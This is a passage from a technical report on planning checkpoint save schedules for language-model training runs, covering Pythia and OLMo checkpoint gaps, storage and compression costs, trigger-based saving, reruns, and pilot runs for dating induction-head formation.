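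A mislabeled model can also distort comparisons between training runs. *Pythia: what the released paths let us see* reports that the public repositories named "pythia-14m" and "pythia-31m" held models trained on deduplicated text until late February 2026, when models trained on the standard text replaced them. A published comparison of random seeds had used the old files for one seed and models trained on the standard text for the other nine, so some of the differences it measured at those two sizes may come from the data. If the 2025 influence study used the public model named "pythia-14m", the original and retrained Pythia-14M runs differed in their text as well as in its order.

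Token counts can be wrong too. Chen and colleagues give 100,000 steps as about 13 million tokens in one table, but their batch size implies 13 billion. Anyone who used the smaller figure in a comparison with Pythia would date BERT's grammar transition a thousand times too early. Recalculating token counts from the batch size and sequence length is safer than copying them.

### Choosing too few of the saved checkpoints

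Researchers can also lose resolution by testing only some of the available checkpoints. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues used 27 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints. They kept every one up to step 1,000, then step 3,000, then one every 10,000 steps from 13,000 to 143,000. This preserved the full release's detail early in the run, but the average gap between the checkpoints on either side of a random moment in the run grew from about 1,000 steps to about 9,800.

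The selection also leaves out step 2,000, the only Pythia checkpoint in the 2.5-to-5-billion-token window when induction heads form. Anyone reusing these 27 checkpoints to study induction would have no checkpoint between 2.1 and 6.3 billion tokens.

The thinner set is probably good enough for the team's own main claim. They found that Pythia's preference for correct word forms began to develop before 100 million tokens and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. Its internal representations of words, measured against those in the finished model, stopped changing much only after 100 billion. That is at least ten times as many tokens, so adding the missing checkpoints would be unlikely to reverse the order. It would help with narrower questions, such as whether the preference levelled off nearer to 3 or to 8 billion tokens, because the full release has five checkpoints between 1 and 10 billion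 and the selection has only three.

The OLMo results show how missing early checkpoints can affect a conclusion. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues describe three phases in Pythia: a flat start, rapid learning and a plateau. In the main text, they say that OLMo 3 appears to follow the same pattern, despite the gap at the start of its released checkpoints. But in an appendix, they say that OLMo 3 is similar to OLMo 2, which they describe as having two phases, with Pythia's first two combined into one.

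The earliest OLMo 2 checkpoint tested is at step 1,000, after about 4.2 billion tokens, while Pythia's flat start was over before 100 million tokens. If Pythia's record also began at 4.2 billion tokens, it would miss the first phase and much of the second. I would therefore not read the two-phase pattern as a difference in how OLMo learns.

The released files can't fill the OLMo gap, but they can fill the Pythia one because the unused checkpoints are still online. Each 10,000-step gap between the selected Pythia checkpoints contains nine unused ones. If a score crosses a threshold once in that gap, a binary search can narrow the crossing to a 1,000-step interval with at most four extra tests.

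## Fitting the schedule to a storage budget

The comparisons of save schedules took the number of checkpoints as given. In practice, a storage limit usually sets that number, through a simple formula:

storage = number of checkpoints × parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter is one weight, which takes 2 bytes to store in 16 bits or 4 bytes in 32 bits. A full training state normally takes 12 bytes per parameter because it stores the weight and Adam's two running averages in 32 bits each. The table applies the formula to Pythia's 154 checkpoints, taking 1 TB as a trillion bytes.

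| Model size | Weights only, 2 bytes | Weights and optimizer state, 12 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.3 TB | 1.8 TB |
| 7 billion | 2.2 TB | 13 TB |
| 70 billion | 22 TB | 129 TB |

The sizes of real releases vary just as widely. *Lossless Compression for LLM Tensor Incremental Snapshots* (Waddington and Constantinescu, 2025) lists 358 checkpoints for Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model from LLM360, and 558 for OLMo-7B. By their file sizes, Amber takes about 5 TB and OLMo nearly 16 TB. OLMo has more checkpoints, and each is twice as large because its weights are in 32 bits. The same list gives 28 GiB for a 16-bit model with 7 billion parameters, about twice the expected size, so it is worth checking the formula against one real file.

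### What storage costs

Hugging Face hosts Pythia and many other released checkpoints. Its *Storage limits* page lists public storage on a "best-effort" basis and 100 GB of private storage for free accounts. Individual paid accounts include up to 10 TB of public storage, and users can add more for $12 per TB per month, or $10 if they buy 50 TB. Extra private storage starts at $18. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) dates the public add-on to February 26, 2026.

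General cloud storage costs about the same. Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* gives hourly rates that work out at about $18.60 per TB per month for standard storage and $1.10 for its archive class. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 154 checkpoints, and leaving out any free allowance, the monthly bill would be:

| Service | Weights only | Weights and optimizer state |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, public add-on | $26 | $155 |
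| Hugging Face, private | $39 | $233 |
| Google Cloud, standard | $40 | $241 |
| Google Cloud, archive | $2.40 | $14 |

AWS's Glacier archive classes have a minimum storage time of 90 or 180 days, according to its *Amazon S3* pricing page, and users who delete a file sooner still pay for the remaining days. Retrieving a file can also cost extra. These classes suit full training states that a team may never open again, but they are a poor choice for checkpoints that researchers will test repeatedly.

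These storage costs are small compared with the cost of training. Training takes roughly 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens needs about 35,000 GPU-hours if each GPU performs 100 trillion operations a second. If a GPU-hour cost $2, the run would cost $70,000, and a year of public storage for all 154 sets of weights would cost $310. A team with that much computing power can probably afford to store more checkpoints than Pythia has. The limit is more likely to be the training cluster's disk quota or funding for storage five years later.

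### Saving, uploading and testing

Saving a checkpoint can pause training. In *BitSnap*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) timed saves of a 3-billion-parameter model on one GPU. The ordinary method paused training for 47.5 seconds per save, compared with 4 seconds for theirs. BitSnap compresses the training state and copies it to the computer's main memory, then a separate process writes it to disk while training continues. This requires extra memory to hold the copy until it is written. Over 154 saves, the pauses would add up to about two hours with the ordinary method and ten minutes with BitSnap. Saving only the weights would be quicker still.

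At one gigabit per second, uploading the 2.2 TB of weights for the 7-billion-parameter model takes about five hours, and uploading the full training states of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 12 days.

Testing can cost more than storage. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, so testing one checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about 23 minutes at the speed assumed above. Testing 154 checkpoints takes 60 GPU-hours, which costs $120 at $2 an hour, as much as four or five months of public storage. Each new test costs the same amount, and tests that require the model to write long answers use the GPU less efficiently.

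Researchers can put off testing, and they don't have to test every checkpoint. They can start with every tenth one, then test more of them around whatever looks interesting. Checkpoints can only be saved during training, so a small testing budget isn't a good reason to save fewer.

### Dropping optimizer state and precision

Leaving out the optimizer state saves the most storage. It cuts a 32-bit checkpoint from 12 bytes per parameter to 4, but the team can no longer resume training exactly from that checkpoint.

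Some methods keep an approximate optimizer state instead. BitSnap sorts the values into clusters and stores each as an 8-bit number, which halves the size. When Peng and colleagues resumed a small GPT-2 model from such a copy, it affected how the loss converged by about 4.5 per cent. Kim and Belyaev (2025), in *An Efficient Compression of Deep Neural Network Checkpoints*, also discard and round values. Peng and colleagues warn that aggressive versions, which can shrink a checkpoint up to 70-fold, may cause a jump in the loss that takes hundreds or thousands of steps to undo. Such a jump might be tolerable after a crash, but not in a rerun meant to show how a transition originally unfolded.

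Going from 32-bit to 16-bit weights halves the size again. The lost precision rarely matters for testing behaviour, since large models usually do most of their calculations in 16 bits, but it matters more for studying how the weights change. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the possible values around 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so a smaller change may not show up in the saved copy. In the GPT-2 model that Peng's group examined, only 15 per cent of the 16-bit weights differed between steps 500 and 501, though nearly all of the 32-bit weights had probably changed. This is a reason to keep closely spaced checkpoints in 32 bits for analyses like Honarvar's, which break down the weight changes between neighbouring checkpoints.

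### Storing differences between neighbouring checkpoints

Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so a team can store one in full and only the differences for the next. A compressor compares the two copies bit by bit, then gives short codes to common patterns. Reversing the process recovers every weight exactly. Waddington and Constantinescu reduced checkpoints to about 60 per cent of their original size this way.

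Ashok (2026), in *ULPack*, compresses checkpoints somewhat further by comparing numbers instead of bits. In one 16-bit format, 1.0 and the next smaller number differ in 11 of their 16 bits, even though no other value lies between them. ULPack puts all possible values in order and stores how many places each weight has moved. Large and small weights tend to move by different numbers of places, so the method also shortens its codes by using the old weight's size to predict the movement. The table gives the compressed size as a share of the original. For BLOOM and Amber, Ashok tested one file from each checkpoint, not the whole model.

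| Model and format | Steps compared | Compressed size |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-176B, bfloat16 | 10,000 and 20,000 | 67% |
| BLOOM-176B, bfloat16 | 15,000 and 20,000 | 62% |
| BLOOM-176B, bfloat16 | 80,000 and 90,000 | 46% |
| BLOOM-176B, bfloat16 | 85,000 and 90,000 | 42% |
| BLOOM-176B, bfloat16 | 90,000 and 91,000 | 33% |
| Amber-7B, bfloat16 | Checkpoints 100 and 101 | 42% |
| Pythia-70M, float16 | 100,000 and 101,000 | 60% |
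| MultiBERTs, 32-bit | 80,000 and 100,000 | 79% |

Neighbouring checkpoints compress less well early in training. At a fixed spacing of 10,000 steps, the compressed size of the BLOOM checkpoints fell steadily during training, from 67 to 46 per cent of the original. Waddington and Constantinescu saw the same trend, and *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) reports sizes as low as 38 per cent for later Amber checkpoints. Updates get smaller over a run, partly because the learning rate usually falls, so fewer bits change between checkpoints.

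These measurements start too late to show how well checkpoints compress during the early transitions. BLOOM had trained on roughly 40 billion tokens by step 10,000, well past the 1 to 5 billion at which induction heads usually form. Checkpoints in that window would compress worse because they come early in training, but spacing them 100 steps apart would offset some or all of that, and nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. It is safer to budget for no savings from compression in that window.

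Compression also offsets only part of the extra storage that a denser schedule needs. Halving the spacing of the BLOOM checkpoints from 10,000 to 5,000 steps shrank each one by only 8 per cent on average, so twice as many checkpoints would take about 1.85 times the space. Even at the end of the run, ten times as many checkpoints would take about seven times the space. The savings are limited because the lowest bits of each weight are close to random and almost always change between checkpoints, however closely spaced. This is also why the 32-bit weights in the table compress so little.

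BitSnap's reported 16-fold compression of weights does not contradict this. It stores one bit per weight to mark whether the weight has changed, plus the new value if it has. For n weights in 16 bits, of which c have changed, the size in bytes is

n/8 + 2c

compared with 2n for a full copy. The ratio can reach 16 only if almost nothing has changed. Peng's group came close to it one step after a full copy, at step 25,001, and still had more than 8 over the next ten steps. With 15 per cent of weights changed, the ratio is 4.7. This is useful for a program that saves every few steps in case of a crash, but checkpoints for study are usually hundreds of steps apart.

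When checkpoints are stored as a chain of differences, a researcher who wants to open the tenth one after a full copy has to decode all ten in turn, and one damaged file makes every later one unreadable until the next full copy. On a single processor thread, ULPack decodes 39 MB a second, or about six minutes for each 14 GB checkpoint in the chain. ZipNN, an older compressor, takes 16 seconds per checkpoint and produces files about 9 per cent larger, which seems the better choice for checkpoints that people will use often. Storing a full copy at every tenth checkpoint limits how many files have to be decoded and how many one damaged file can affect. If the other nine compress to 60 per cent of their original size, the average is 64 per cent.

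### Deduplicated storage

Some hosts remove repeated data automatically. Hugging Face's *Deduplication* page describes splitting files into chunks of about 64 KB and storing only the chunks that are not already there. A chunk holds about 32,000 16-bit weights, and if one of them changes, the whole chunk has to be stored again. If one weight in 10,000 changed at random, only 4 per cent of chunks would stay the same. Ordinary pretraining changes far more weights than that in a single step, so deduplication should save almost no space.

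Deduplication works when whole sections of a model stay fixed. *ZipLLM* (2025) traces most of the repeated chunks it examined to repeated blocks of weights, and Hugging Face's 2026 announcement of a storage service for files such as checkpoints gives the example of models with large frozen parts, which are common in fine-tuning. Even in fine-tuning, the savings vary. Hugging Face's *From Files to Chunks* (2024) claims 30 to 85 per cent for some fine-tuned models and many checkpoints, while its *Visualizing XLM-RoBERTa Finetune Dedupe* measures about 17 per cent for one family of fine-tuned models. Whether a customer saves money also depends on the contract, since the 2026 announcement promises billing by deduplicated size only to Enterprise customers.

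### Why crash recovery needs a different interval

Teams already have a well-known formula for how often to save, but it answers a different question. The Young-Daly formula gives the interval that wastes the least computing time on a machine that sometimes crashes. Suppose that each save stops training for C seconds, saves are T seconds apart, and the machine runs for M seconds on average between failures. Saving then takes up about C/T of the time. A crash destroys T/2 seconds of work on average, so repeating lost work takes up about T/(2M). The total is smallest when these two are equal, which gives

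T = √(2 × C × M)

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 GPUs. Peng and colleagues put its failures at 8 a day, so M is 3 hours, or 10,800 seconds. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* assumes 2.5 seconds per save for a model of this size. The formula gives an interval of √(2 × 2.5 × 10,800), or about 232 seconds, which agrees with Epoch AI's figure of 4 minutes. Saving and repeating lost work each take about 1 per cent of the time.

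Over the 54 days of that run, saving every 232 seconds would produce about 20,000 copies. Their 16-bit weights alone would fill 16,000 TB. Recovery copies fit within a storage budget only because the software deletes the old ones.

The formula doesn't account for the model being trained. Waddington and Constantinescu take from earlier studies a range of one cluster failure every 4 to 22 hours. Across that range, the same 2.5-second save gives intervals of about 4.5 to 10.5 minutes, but induction heads would form at the same step. More reliable hardware lengthens the recommended interval and faster saving shortens it, but neither changes how many steps a transition takes. The formula also assumes that training stops during a save, so it fits poorly when most of the saving happens in the background.

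Recovery saves can still reduce the number of extra saves a study needs. If one falls on a scheduled step, the team can keep its weights and delete the rest, without pausing training again.

### From a budget to a list of steps

A team can get from a storage limit to a save schedule in six stages.

1. Fix the budget S in bytes, counting the whole time the files have to stay online.
2. Decide how many full training states to keep, and compute the number of checkpoints. With P parameters, f full states at 12 bytes per parameter and weights-only checkpoints at 2 bytes, the number of weights-only checkpoints is S/(2P) − 6f. Each full state costs as much as six of them.
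3. List the transitions of interest, with the expected start and duration of each in steps. For another model's figures, convert through tokens and allow a margin for the difference in batch size.
4. Reserve checkpoints for those transitions, at most w/k steps apart (the duration divided by the number of checkpoints wanted) across the whole range where the change might happen.
5. Spread the rest over the remaining training, evenly or with growing gaps, depending on where unexpected changes seem most likely.
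6. Place the full states just before the listed transitions and at a few points later on, so that the team can rerun those stretches.

Compression is better left out of the first calculation. Once the run has produced a few checkpoints, the team can measure how well they compress and use the space saved for extra checkpoints later in training.

### A 7-billion-parameter run with 1 TB and with 10 TB

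Suppose a team trains a model with 7 billion parameters for 143,000 steps at Pythia's batch size. Each set of 16-bit weights takes 14 GB and each full state takes 84 GB. The team wants to see previous-token and induction heads form, which happened between about steps 480 and 1,900 in the smaller Pythia models. It reserves steps 300 to 2,400 to allow for earlier starts and the wider published ranges. It also wants some protection against loss spikes and late changes it can't predict.

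With 1 TB, the team can keep 2 full states and 59 sets of weights. With 10 TB, it can keep 7 full states and 672 sets of weights, for a total of 679 checkpoints.

| | 1 TB | 10 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Up to step 256 | 4 checkpoints: steps 0, 64, 128 and 256 | 10 checkpoints: step 0 and the powers of two |
| Steps 300 to 2,400 | 22 checkpoints, every 100 steps | 106 checkpoints, every 20 steps |
| After step 2,400 | 35 checkpoints, with gaps growing from about 1,000 to 7,000 steps | 563 checkpoints, every 250 steps from step 2,500 |
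| Full states, included above | Step 300 and about step 70,000 | Step 300 and every 20,000 steps up to 120,000 |
| Total | 61 checkpoints, 0.99 TB | 679 checkpoints, 10.0 TB |

The smaller plan already works well for induction heads. It has about 14 checkpoints during the transition, compared with Pythia's two, and estimating the time of a change as the midpoint between the checkpoints on either side would be wrong by at most 50 steps. The plan would probably separate the rise of the previous-token heads from that of the induction heads, but there would be only a 30 per cent chance of a checkpoint falling between two events 30 steps apart.

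Later in training, the smaller plan shows only slow changes. It would save about a dozen checkpoints during a change like the spread of attention sinks in OLMo-1B. But checkpoints near step 100,000 are about 5,900 steps apart, so the estimated time of a sudden change could be off by nearly 3,000 steps, and there would be a 5 per cent chance of saving a checkpoint during a 300-step loss spike.

The larger plan fixes most of these problems. Every 300-step spike after step 2,500 contains at least one checkpoint, and the estimated step of a sudden late change is off by at most 125 steps. A 50-step spike still has only a one-in-five chance of containing a checkpoint. The checkpoints alone also can't identify the text that triggered a change, because the 250 steps between checkpoints cover 256,000 training sequences.

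The extra space helps less with induction heads. It reduces the largest dating error from 50 steps to 10, but the tests may be too imprecise for the closer spacing to help. If a score rises from 50 to 100 per cent over the 1,400-step transition, it gains about 0.7 percentage points between neighbouring checkpoints, which is less than half the standard error of a 1,000-question test at chance level. The team would need a larger test, or a smoother measure such as the attention score, to make use of the 20-step spacing.

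With Hugging Face's public storage add-on, the smaller plan would cost $12 a month and the larger $120. Testing every checkpoint once on 10 million tokens would take about 24 GPU-hours for the smaller plan and 264 for the larger, still less than 1 per cent of the computing time for training. If each save stalled the run for 4 seconds, the larger plan would add about 45 minutes to training.

A team with a budget in between should use the additional space for late checkpoints first. With 3 TB and four full states, it could keep the early part of the 1 TB plan and save a checkpoint about every 840 steps for the rest of the run.

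## Recovering detail without keeping more checkpoints

When storage limits the number of checkpoints, a team can still learn what happened between them. It can measure the model during training, or hold recent copies for a short time and keep them only if something happens. It can also rerun part of the training, or first train a model that needs less compute to find out where the main run needs closely spaced checkpoints.

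### Measuring during the run

The training program has the model in memory at every step, so it can run a short test every few steps and store only the scores. The researcher should choose the test inputs before training and use the same ones each time, so that any change in the score comes from the model.

These tests can take very little compute. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) measured induction by drawing a random sequence of 8 to 20 tokens, repeating it once, and averaging a head's attention to the correct earlier position over 100 such sequences. That is about 2,800 tokens, compared with 2.1 million in a Pythia batch. Running a model takes about a third as much arithmetic per token as training it, so the test adds about 0.04 per cent to the arithmetic of one training step. The pause while the program switches to the test probably takes longer than the test's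 arithmetic.

The scores also take up little space. A 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 scores per test. Storing them every ten steps for 143,000 steps takes about 60 MB, compared with 14 GB for one checkpoint. Storing every head's score is worthwhile because nobody knows beforehand which heads will matter. For example, the strongest induction head was in layer 3 of Pythia-14M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M, counting from zero. Storing only the highest score would also hide cases where one head takes over from another, as Xu found in OLMoE.

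An attention score measures which tokens a head attends to, but not whether the head's output affects the model's predictions. Chen, Luo and Pan therefore also removed the main induction head from Pythia-14M at different points in training and measured how much the model's score for the correct token fell. This drop grew over the same period as the attention score, so the attention score, which takes less compute to measure, was a good substitute for the removal test in that model.

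The main drawback is that researchers have to decide in advance what to measure. Saving the loss on each token of a fixed set of texts, such as 100 texts of 512 tokens, leaves more options open than saving the average loss. Researchers could later use the saved losses to calculate the in-context learning score that Olsson and colleagues used, or to compare the loss on tokens that repeat an earlier phrase with the loss on tokens that don't. Measuring these losses every ten steps adds less than 0.1 per cent to the training computation and takes about 1.5 GB of storage for the whole run.

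Saved scores can't replace the weights, however, for later experiments such as removing a head.

### Saving when a trigger fires

A team can keep a rolling set of temporary checkpoints and make them permanent when a measurement changes suddenly:

1. Every r steps, save the weights to a temporary folder. If it holds more than K copies, delete the oldest.
2. Every m steps, measure a quantity x, such as the loss on fixed texts or the highest induction score.
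3. Subtract the recent trend from x, then compare the result with its average and standard deviation over, say, the previous 200 readings.
4. If the difference is more than z standard deviations on c readings in a row, move all the temporary copies to permanent storage.
5. Keep every new copy for the next A steps, then go back to deleting old ones.

With r = 50 and K = 20, the temporary copies reach back at least 950 steps. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they take up 280 GB. If A = 1,000, each alarm saves about 40 copies, or 560 GB, to permanent storage, although the team can delete some after looking at the results.

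The temporary copies have to reach back further than the delay between the start of the transition and the alarm. In Pythia-14M, the induction score rose between about steps 1,200 and 2,000. An alarm halfway through the rise would come about 400 steps after it started, so the copies would still include the model from before the rise.

False alarms depend on the threshold and the number of readings. Suppose x is measured every ten steps for 143,000 steps, and its random variation follows a bell curve and is independent from one reading to the next. A threshold of three standard deviations would give about 19 false alarms, counting only increases. Requiring two such readings in a row reduces the expected number to about 0.03. This delays the alarm by only ten steps, which hardly matters when the copies go back 950 steps. Real losses produce extreme values more often than a bell curve would,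 so a team should test its threshold on the log of an earlier run.

Watching many measurements raises the number of false alarms. Separate alarms on 1,024 heads would give hundreds, even with a threshold of four standard deviations. A fixed threshold on the highest score among the heads is simpler. Chen, Luo and Pan put the background level of their induction score at about 0.1 and considered a head formed at 0.4 to 0.5, so an alarm at 0.2 would be reasonable for their test.

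The average loss is a good trigger for catching loss spikes, but it can miss changes in particular heads or abilities and may react late to instability. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 more Pythia models, with nine new seeds for each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs had loss spikes and finished with unusually low accuracy. These two runs' weight statistics, such as overall size and variance, began to differ from those of the other eight long before their test scores fell.

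Weight statistics might therefore give an earlier warning, but the study doesn't show that this would work during training. The team found the pattern by analysing complete runs, and needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final accuracy reliably.

A trigger that compares x with its recent average can also miss slow changes, because the average moves with them. This matters less, because widely spaced checkpoints can usually capture a slow change.

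Some training libraries already have parts of this system. OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.train.callbacks.checkpointer* has separate settings for permanent checkpoints, temporary checkpoints and a list of fixed steps. The list can hold any of the save schedules discussed earlier. But the library keeps only the newest temporary checkpoint, so keeping a longer rolling set requires custom code.

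That code also has to prevent preserved checkpoints from being deleted when a run restarts. On restart, OLMo-core uses step numbers to identify temporary checkpoints. Under the default removal setting, it could misclassify copies preserved by the trigger as temporary and delete them. Moving those copies to a different folder avoids this.

The code could also block new temporary saves, using a feature in OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.train.callbacks.callback*. This would protect the newest temporary checkpoint, since the library deletes it only after saving another. But if the run crashes while the block is on, it has fewer recent checkpoints to restart from.

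Other libraries come closer to keeping a rolling set of recent checkpoints. Google's *Boost Training Goodput* describes a setting in its MaxText library that starts a new save as soon as the last one finishes, and gives an example that keeps the latest ten. With this setting, the number of steps between checkpoints depends on how long each save takes. The Kempner Institute's training library has a setting for how many recent checkpoints to keep. Levanter, another open library, keeps one temporary checkpoint and replaces it on a timer.

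MosaicML's *Source code for composer.callbacks.checkpoint_saver* lets a function decide when to save based on the current state of training, so the function is a convenient place for a trigger. Without a rolling set of recent checkpoints, though, it can only save the model after the trigger fires.

### Rerunning a stretch

If a team has kept a full training state from before a transition, it can load that state and train through the same stretch again, saving checkpoints more often. This also works for transitions that nobody thought to measure the first time.

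For the 7-billion-parameter run in the storage example, rerunning from step 300 to step 2,400 would take about 510 GPU-hours, or 1.5 per cent of the original training, and cost about $1,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Rerunning a later transition can cost more because the nearest full state may be much earlier. With full states every 20,000 steps, reaching a random point takes 10,000 steps on average and costs about $4,900. Storing an extra full state costs only about $1 a month, so a team that expects to rerun parts of training should save full states more often.

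Besides the full training state, the rerun needs the same learning-rate schedule, the same text in the same order, the same batch size and, ideally, the same software and hardware. EleutherAI's instructions for reproducing Pythia, preserved on Ecosyste.ms, specify a version of its training library and provide the text already converted to tokens. Anyone using a different number of GPUs has to adjust other settings so that each batch still contains 1,024 sequences.

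EleutherAI offers Pythia's optimizer states for download only for the final step and asks researchers to email for the others. To study early transitions, researchers can start from step 0, where they don't need a saved optimizer state because Adam's running averages are all zero. Training a 7-billion-parameter model from step 0 to step 2,400 takes about 590 GPU-hours, only 80 more than starting from step 300.

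A rerun can go wrong without any error message. According to OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.train.trainer*, the library by default loads the optimizer state and data position if the checkpoint contains them, and continues without them if it doesn't. A researcher could therefore restart the optimizer from scratch without noticing. Comparing the rerun's first few hundred losses with the original log is a simple check.

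Even a correct rerun may not match the original exactly. GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and these tiny differences can grow over many steps. No one seems to have published a test of how much these differences shift the timing of a transition.

Rounding differences probably wouldn't much change when induction heads form, though the evidence is indirect. When Chen, Luo and Pan retrained Pythia models with random training samples removed, the induction scores hardly changed, and rounding differences disturb training much less than removing samples does.

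Loss spikes are less predictable. When LLM360 restarted K2-65B from a checkpoint before its first large spike, training continued normally. If the restart used the same batches, even small differences were enough to prevent the spike. If LLM360 changed the batches, we can't tell from this case whether an exact rerun would have reproduced the spike.

Researchers can check a rerun against both the original run's loss log and its next saved checkpoint. If the two runs diverge before the transition, the rerun can't narrow down when the transition happened in the original run.

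### Pilot runs and *Mechanistic Data Attribution*

A pilot run is a smaller or shorter training run that a team uses to plan the main one. At the speed assumed earlier, training a 160-million-parameter model for 2,400 steps with Pythia's batch size takes about 13 GPU-hours, though small models often run less efficiently. The pilot should use the same data, batch size and sequence length as the main run.

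The pilot should also use the main run's learning-rate schedule and stop early. If a 2,400-step pilot spent the same 1 per cent of its steps on warm-up as Pythia, the warm-up would last only 24 steps instead of 1,430, and induction heads might form at a different time.

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan studied which training samples cause induction heads to form. Pythia's public checkpoints were too far apart for this, so they repeated only the early part of training for the four smallest models and saved checkpoints much more often while the heads were forming. The whole study took about 800 GPU-hours.

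For each training sample z in the chosen window, they estimated its influence on the head:

influence(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on that sample, ∇f is the gradient of a test of the head's behaviour, and H describes the curvature of the loss. All three cover only the head's weights. A sample has a large positive influence if training on it would move those weights in a direction that improves the head's behaviour.

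They then retrained the models, repeating or leaving out the most influential samples, in most cases up to about 10 per cent of the samples in the window. Repeating them made induction heads form sooner, and leaving them out delayed or weakened the heads. Repeating or leaving out random samples had little effect. In-context learning improved or worsened along with the heads, which supports Olsson and colleagues' view that the two are connected.

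Many of the most influential samples were highly repetitive, such as computer code or long strings of the same few characters. Chen, Luo and Pan also divided the window into 100-step intervals to see whether these samples were concentrated just before the heads formed, but found them spread evenly throughout.

A further test on steps 1,400 to 1,500 replaced the influential samples with ones from earlier or later in training. Samples from steps 1,000 to 1,100, 1,300 to 1,400 and 1,900 to 2,000 all worked better than random replacements. Induction scores continued to rise even when 95 per cent of the samples in the window were ignored. This is less surprising because Adam partly compensates for smaller gradients.

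These results suggest that no single batch triggers induction heads. They seem to form gradually from many samples, even though the score rises abruptly. If so, narrowing the bracket to a few steps would not reveal a batch that caused them. But the timing experiments used only Pythia-14M, and other transitions may depend on particular data.

### Can a pilot date a transition in the main run?

A pilot run can predict when a transition will happen only if the timing varies little between seeds and model sizes. For induction heads, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* found little variation between seeds.

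*PolyPythias* has more seeds, but its evidence on timing is less direct. It used a statistical model to sort each run's checkpoints into five stages, based on measurements of the weights. The table gives the average step at which each new stage began and how much that step varied between seeds. The 410M row leaves out the two runs with loss spikes.

| Model | Second stage | Third stage | Fourth stage | Fifth stage |
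|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31M | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 69,000 ± 2,100 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
| 70M | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160M | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410M | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

In the four smaller sizes, the dates usually varied by a few thousand steps or less. The zero for Pythia-160M means only that every seed changed between the same two checkpoints, which are 1,000 steps apart. The 410-million-parameter runs varied far more, even without the two outliers. Van der Wal and colleagues leave explaining this to future work.

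These stages describe broad changes in the weights, so they may vary more or less than the formation of a particular kind of head. Still, they suggest that a single pilot run is a poor guide to exactly when changes happen late in training. Two pilots with different seeds would at least show whether the timing is stable at that size.

Loss spikes are even harder to predict from a pilot. Among the 50 runs in *PolyPythias*, only the two 410-million-parameter outliers had them. A pilot with a smaller model would not have shown any spikes, and neither would most pilots at 410 million parameters.

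The effect of model size on when induction heads start to form is less clear than the earlier formula suggests. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* found no significant effect, but its 95 per cent confidence interval includes substantial ones. For a model 44 times larger, such as one with 7 billion parameters instead of 160 million, the interval runs from a start 39 per cent earlier to one 60 per cent later.

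Very small models do seem to behave differently. For each head, Chen, Luo and Pan analysed a window chosen to cover its formation. The next table shows where those windows end.

| Model | End of previous-token window | End of induction window |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | Step 1,200 | Step 2,000 |
| Pythia-31M | Step 1,100 | Step 1,200 |
| Pythia-70M | Step 900 | Step 1,000 |
| Pythia-160M | Step 700 | Step 800 |

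The heads may not have been equally developed at the end of each window, so differences of 100 or 200 steps mean little. But the induction score in Pythia-14M began rising steeply at about step 1,200, after the window for Pythia-160M had ended. The formula was fitted without Pythia-14M or Pythia-31M, which may be why it doesn't reflect this difference. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* found similar timing in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, so a pilot of at least 160 million parameters is a safer choice.

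Pythia-14M was still useful for finding influential data. Chen, Luo and Pan used patterns from its most influential samples to create artificial training text, which raised induction scores by about 10 to 16 per cent across the four model sizes. For Pythia-160M, this text worked better than text based on that model's own influential samples. A very small pilot may therefore help to show what kind of data encourages a transition, even if it is a poor guide to when the transition happens.

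A team can allow for these uncertainties by saving densely over a wider range of steps than the pilot suggests. If induction heads start forming at step 500 in a 160-million-parameter pilot, they should start forming between about steps 310 and 800 in a 7-billion-parameter model, based on the confidence interval for model size. The team should save densely from somewhat before step 310, to allow for variation between seeds, until the induction score levels off.
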